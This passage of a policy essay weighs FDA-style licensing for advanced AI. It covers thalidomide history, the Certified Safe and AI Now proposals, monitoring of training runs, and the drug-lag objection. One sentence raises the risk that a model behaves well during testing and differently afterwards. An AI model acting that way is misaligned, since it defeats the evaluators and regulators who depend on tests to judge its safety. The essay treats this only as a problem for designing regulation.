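The 1962 case supports preparing early, since most of the law's text was ready before Mintz's article appeared. A reader who replied to Elmore suggested a similar approach for AI: keep finished proposals in reserve, build relationships with officials, and avoid wasting credibility on claims that people won't accept until something happens. Elmore agreed but doubted that such proposals would make much progress unless someone had already done the slow work of persuading the public.

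But legislators in a hurry will use whatever is ready. Cohen's rule on manufacturing standards had nothing to do with thalidomide, but it was useful and did no harm. The result could be worse with AI if the only finished bill dealt with the public release of models, because Congress could pass it after an accident inside a company and leave the cause untouched. People who prepare bills therefore have to think about several kinds of disaster, including ones their favourite proposal would not address.

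Records are the safest thing to prepare because they are useful whatever goes wrong. Merrell's poor records hampered both the FDA and the survivors. In the hospital example, investigators would need to know which hospitals used the AI system, which version each one had, and what it had done. A law could require companies and hospitals to keep this information even if people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

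Developing tests for AI models may be more urgent than drafting bills. Congress could ask for "well-controlled investigations" in 1962 because researchers already knew how to run them. *Certified Safe* recommends starting early on three tasks: better methods for evaluating models, a list of conditions that a model must meet before release, and ways to detect large uses of computing power. Without the first two, a regulator could have the legal power to refuse a model but no good way to decide when to use that power. If Hinton's guess of a year or two is even roughly right, an AI regulator would not have the almost seven years that the FDA took to define an adequate drug trial.

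Javorsky also argues for acting early because laws made after a disaster may be too strict. She says regulators reacted to accidents such as Chernobyl with excessive rules on nuclear power, which deprived people of clean energy. Her example is not ideal, because the United States had already been licensing reactors for decades when Chernobyl exploded, so some of that loss may come from licensing itself rather than from the accident. Her worry is still reasonable, since officials who have just seen a disaster have little incentive to ask what benefits their rules will prevent.

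### Where AI differs from drugs

Even a well-prepared law could fail if drug licensing is the wrong model. Carpenter and Ezell list several conditions that make licensing work for drugs but may not hold for AI. They think new tests and institutions could eventually create the missing conditions, and they don't say that licensing AI is impossible.

The first difficulty is deciding what the regulator approves. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients. After an AI model is released, however, the company can retrain it slightly, and a customer can connect it to tools that let it act on other computers. Either change may make the model more dangerous. The regulator will be overwhelmed if every change needs approval, but if none does, what it approved will no longer be what people use.

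The AI Now Institute would therefore apply FDA-style rules mainly to particular uses of AI. Testing whether a system detects tumours is easier than listing everything a general model might do. For general models, the institute suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which tries to stop one firm's failure from spreading through the financial system. Rules for particular uses would suit the hospital example, where a regulator could test the system that controls the machines, but they would have done little about the July break-in, which happened during a test.

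*Certified Safe* starts from the general model and borrows mainly from the way the United States certifies aircraft. A company would need permission before a large training run. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on the tests the model must pass, and the company would run them before release. Checking a model at several stages reduces the chance that the released model differs from the approved one. These checks don't control what customers do to the model afterwards, although the plan includes safety requirements that continue after release.

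The second difficulty is that nobody knows all the ways AI could cause harm. Regulators know that drugs often damage the liver, and they have standard ways of measuring the damage. For many AI risks, experts can describe a possible disaster but can't put a reliable probability on it, and there may be other risks nobody has imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tested whether financial firms could survive various shocks, but the tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. AI testers can make the same mistake. Unlike a molecule, an advanced model might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

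A defender of licensing can reply that thalidomide was also an unmeasured risk, and that the FDA's reviewers held it back without knowing that it caused limb defects. This is a good but limited reply, because putting the burden of proof on the company protects the public against some dangers that nobody has identified.

But the reviewers knew roughly what would satisfy them, such as case histories of women who had taken thalidomide throughout pregnancy. What evidence should be enough for a frontier model is much less clear. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in July 2026 that nobody knew what had made the withheld models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Putting the burden of proof on companies does little good if nobody can say how to meet it, because the regulator will then either refuse everything or approve models on arbitrary grounds.

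The third difficulty is seeing what companies do. Drug trials involve hospitals, doctors and patients outside the company, and insurers will rarely pay for an unapproved medicine. An AI company can train, test and use a model without telling anyone. The model can also be dangerous before release because somebody can steal it and run it, whereas a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf. *Certified Safe* puts unauthorised use, including use inside the company, first among the obstacles to its plan.

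Large training runs are hard to hide completely because they need big data centres and a lot of electricity. A regulator could ask the owners of those data centres to report such runs. Reporting will become less reliable if researchers find ways to build dangerous models with less computing power, and it can't cover developers in countries that don't cooperate.

Monitoring companies also takes many people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and even the FDA struggles to make companies finish their work once a drug is on sale. Five years after the FDA's new drug approvals of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further. The AI Now Institute concludes that a regulator has the most power before a product reaches the market, when the company still needs something from the regulator. This favours approval before release,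 but it also means that a mistaken approval would be hard to correct.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug licensing took most of a century to develop, and that the laws of 1938 and 1962 depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics as well as on crises. They suggest learning first from registration, reporting and incident databases. If AI is closer to the medicines of 1906 than to those of 1962, a disaster could lead Congress to license it before anyone knew how to do it.

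### The objection about delay

Other critics think the FDA is a bad model even for regulating drugs. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the administration might release advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", like "an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in 2026 after his remarks, responds by pointing to the drug lag. The FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The article cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to such drugs.

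According to the article, delays could do more damage with AI than with drugs. Delaying a drug harms the patients who need it, but delaying an AI model could hold back medicine, computer security and many other fields at once. The article also notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be out of date in 10 to 15 months.

This last comparison is misleading, because the 10 to 15 years include discovering and testing the drug, not just waiting for the FDA. Many tests of AI models take days or weeks. A 30-day review, the longest that the June 2026 order allowed, would take up about 8 percent of a model's life if companies replaced it after a year. Customers could usually keep using the previous model during the review.

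The critics have a better point about harms that take a long time to appear. A 30-day review could not show how years of talking to a chatbot affect a child. A regulator would have to approve the model without that evidence or hold it back until a long trial ended, when it would be obsolete. Short reviews are therefore better suited to dangers that a test can reveal quickly, such as a model's skill at hacking.

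Javorsky accepts much of the criticism of the FDA. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and she thinks regulators' growing fear of risk was one of the main causes. The cost of approval has also made small drug companies dependent on large ones. She would still license AI, because she thinks companies that compete on speed will otherwise neglect safety.

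Critics expect licensing to favour large AI companies in the same way, since a start-up can't afford a department of lawyers. *Certified Safe* proposes limiting the burden by covering only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, which small companies can't afford. But it acknowledges that computing power may be a poor guide to danger. A threshold high enough to protect small companies could miss a small but dangerous model, and lowering it would bring those companies back under the licensing burden.
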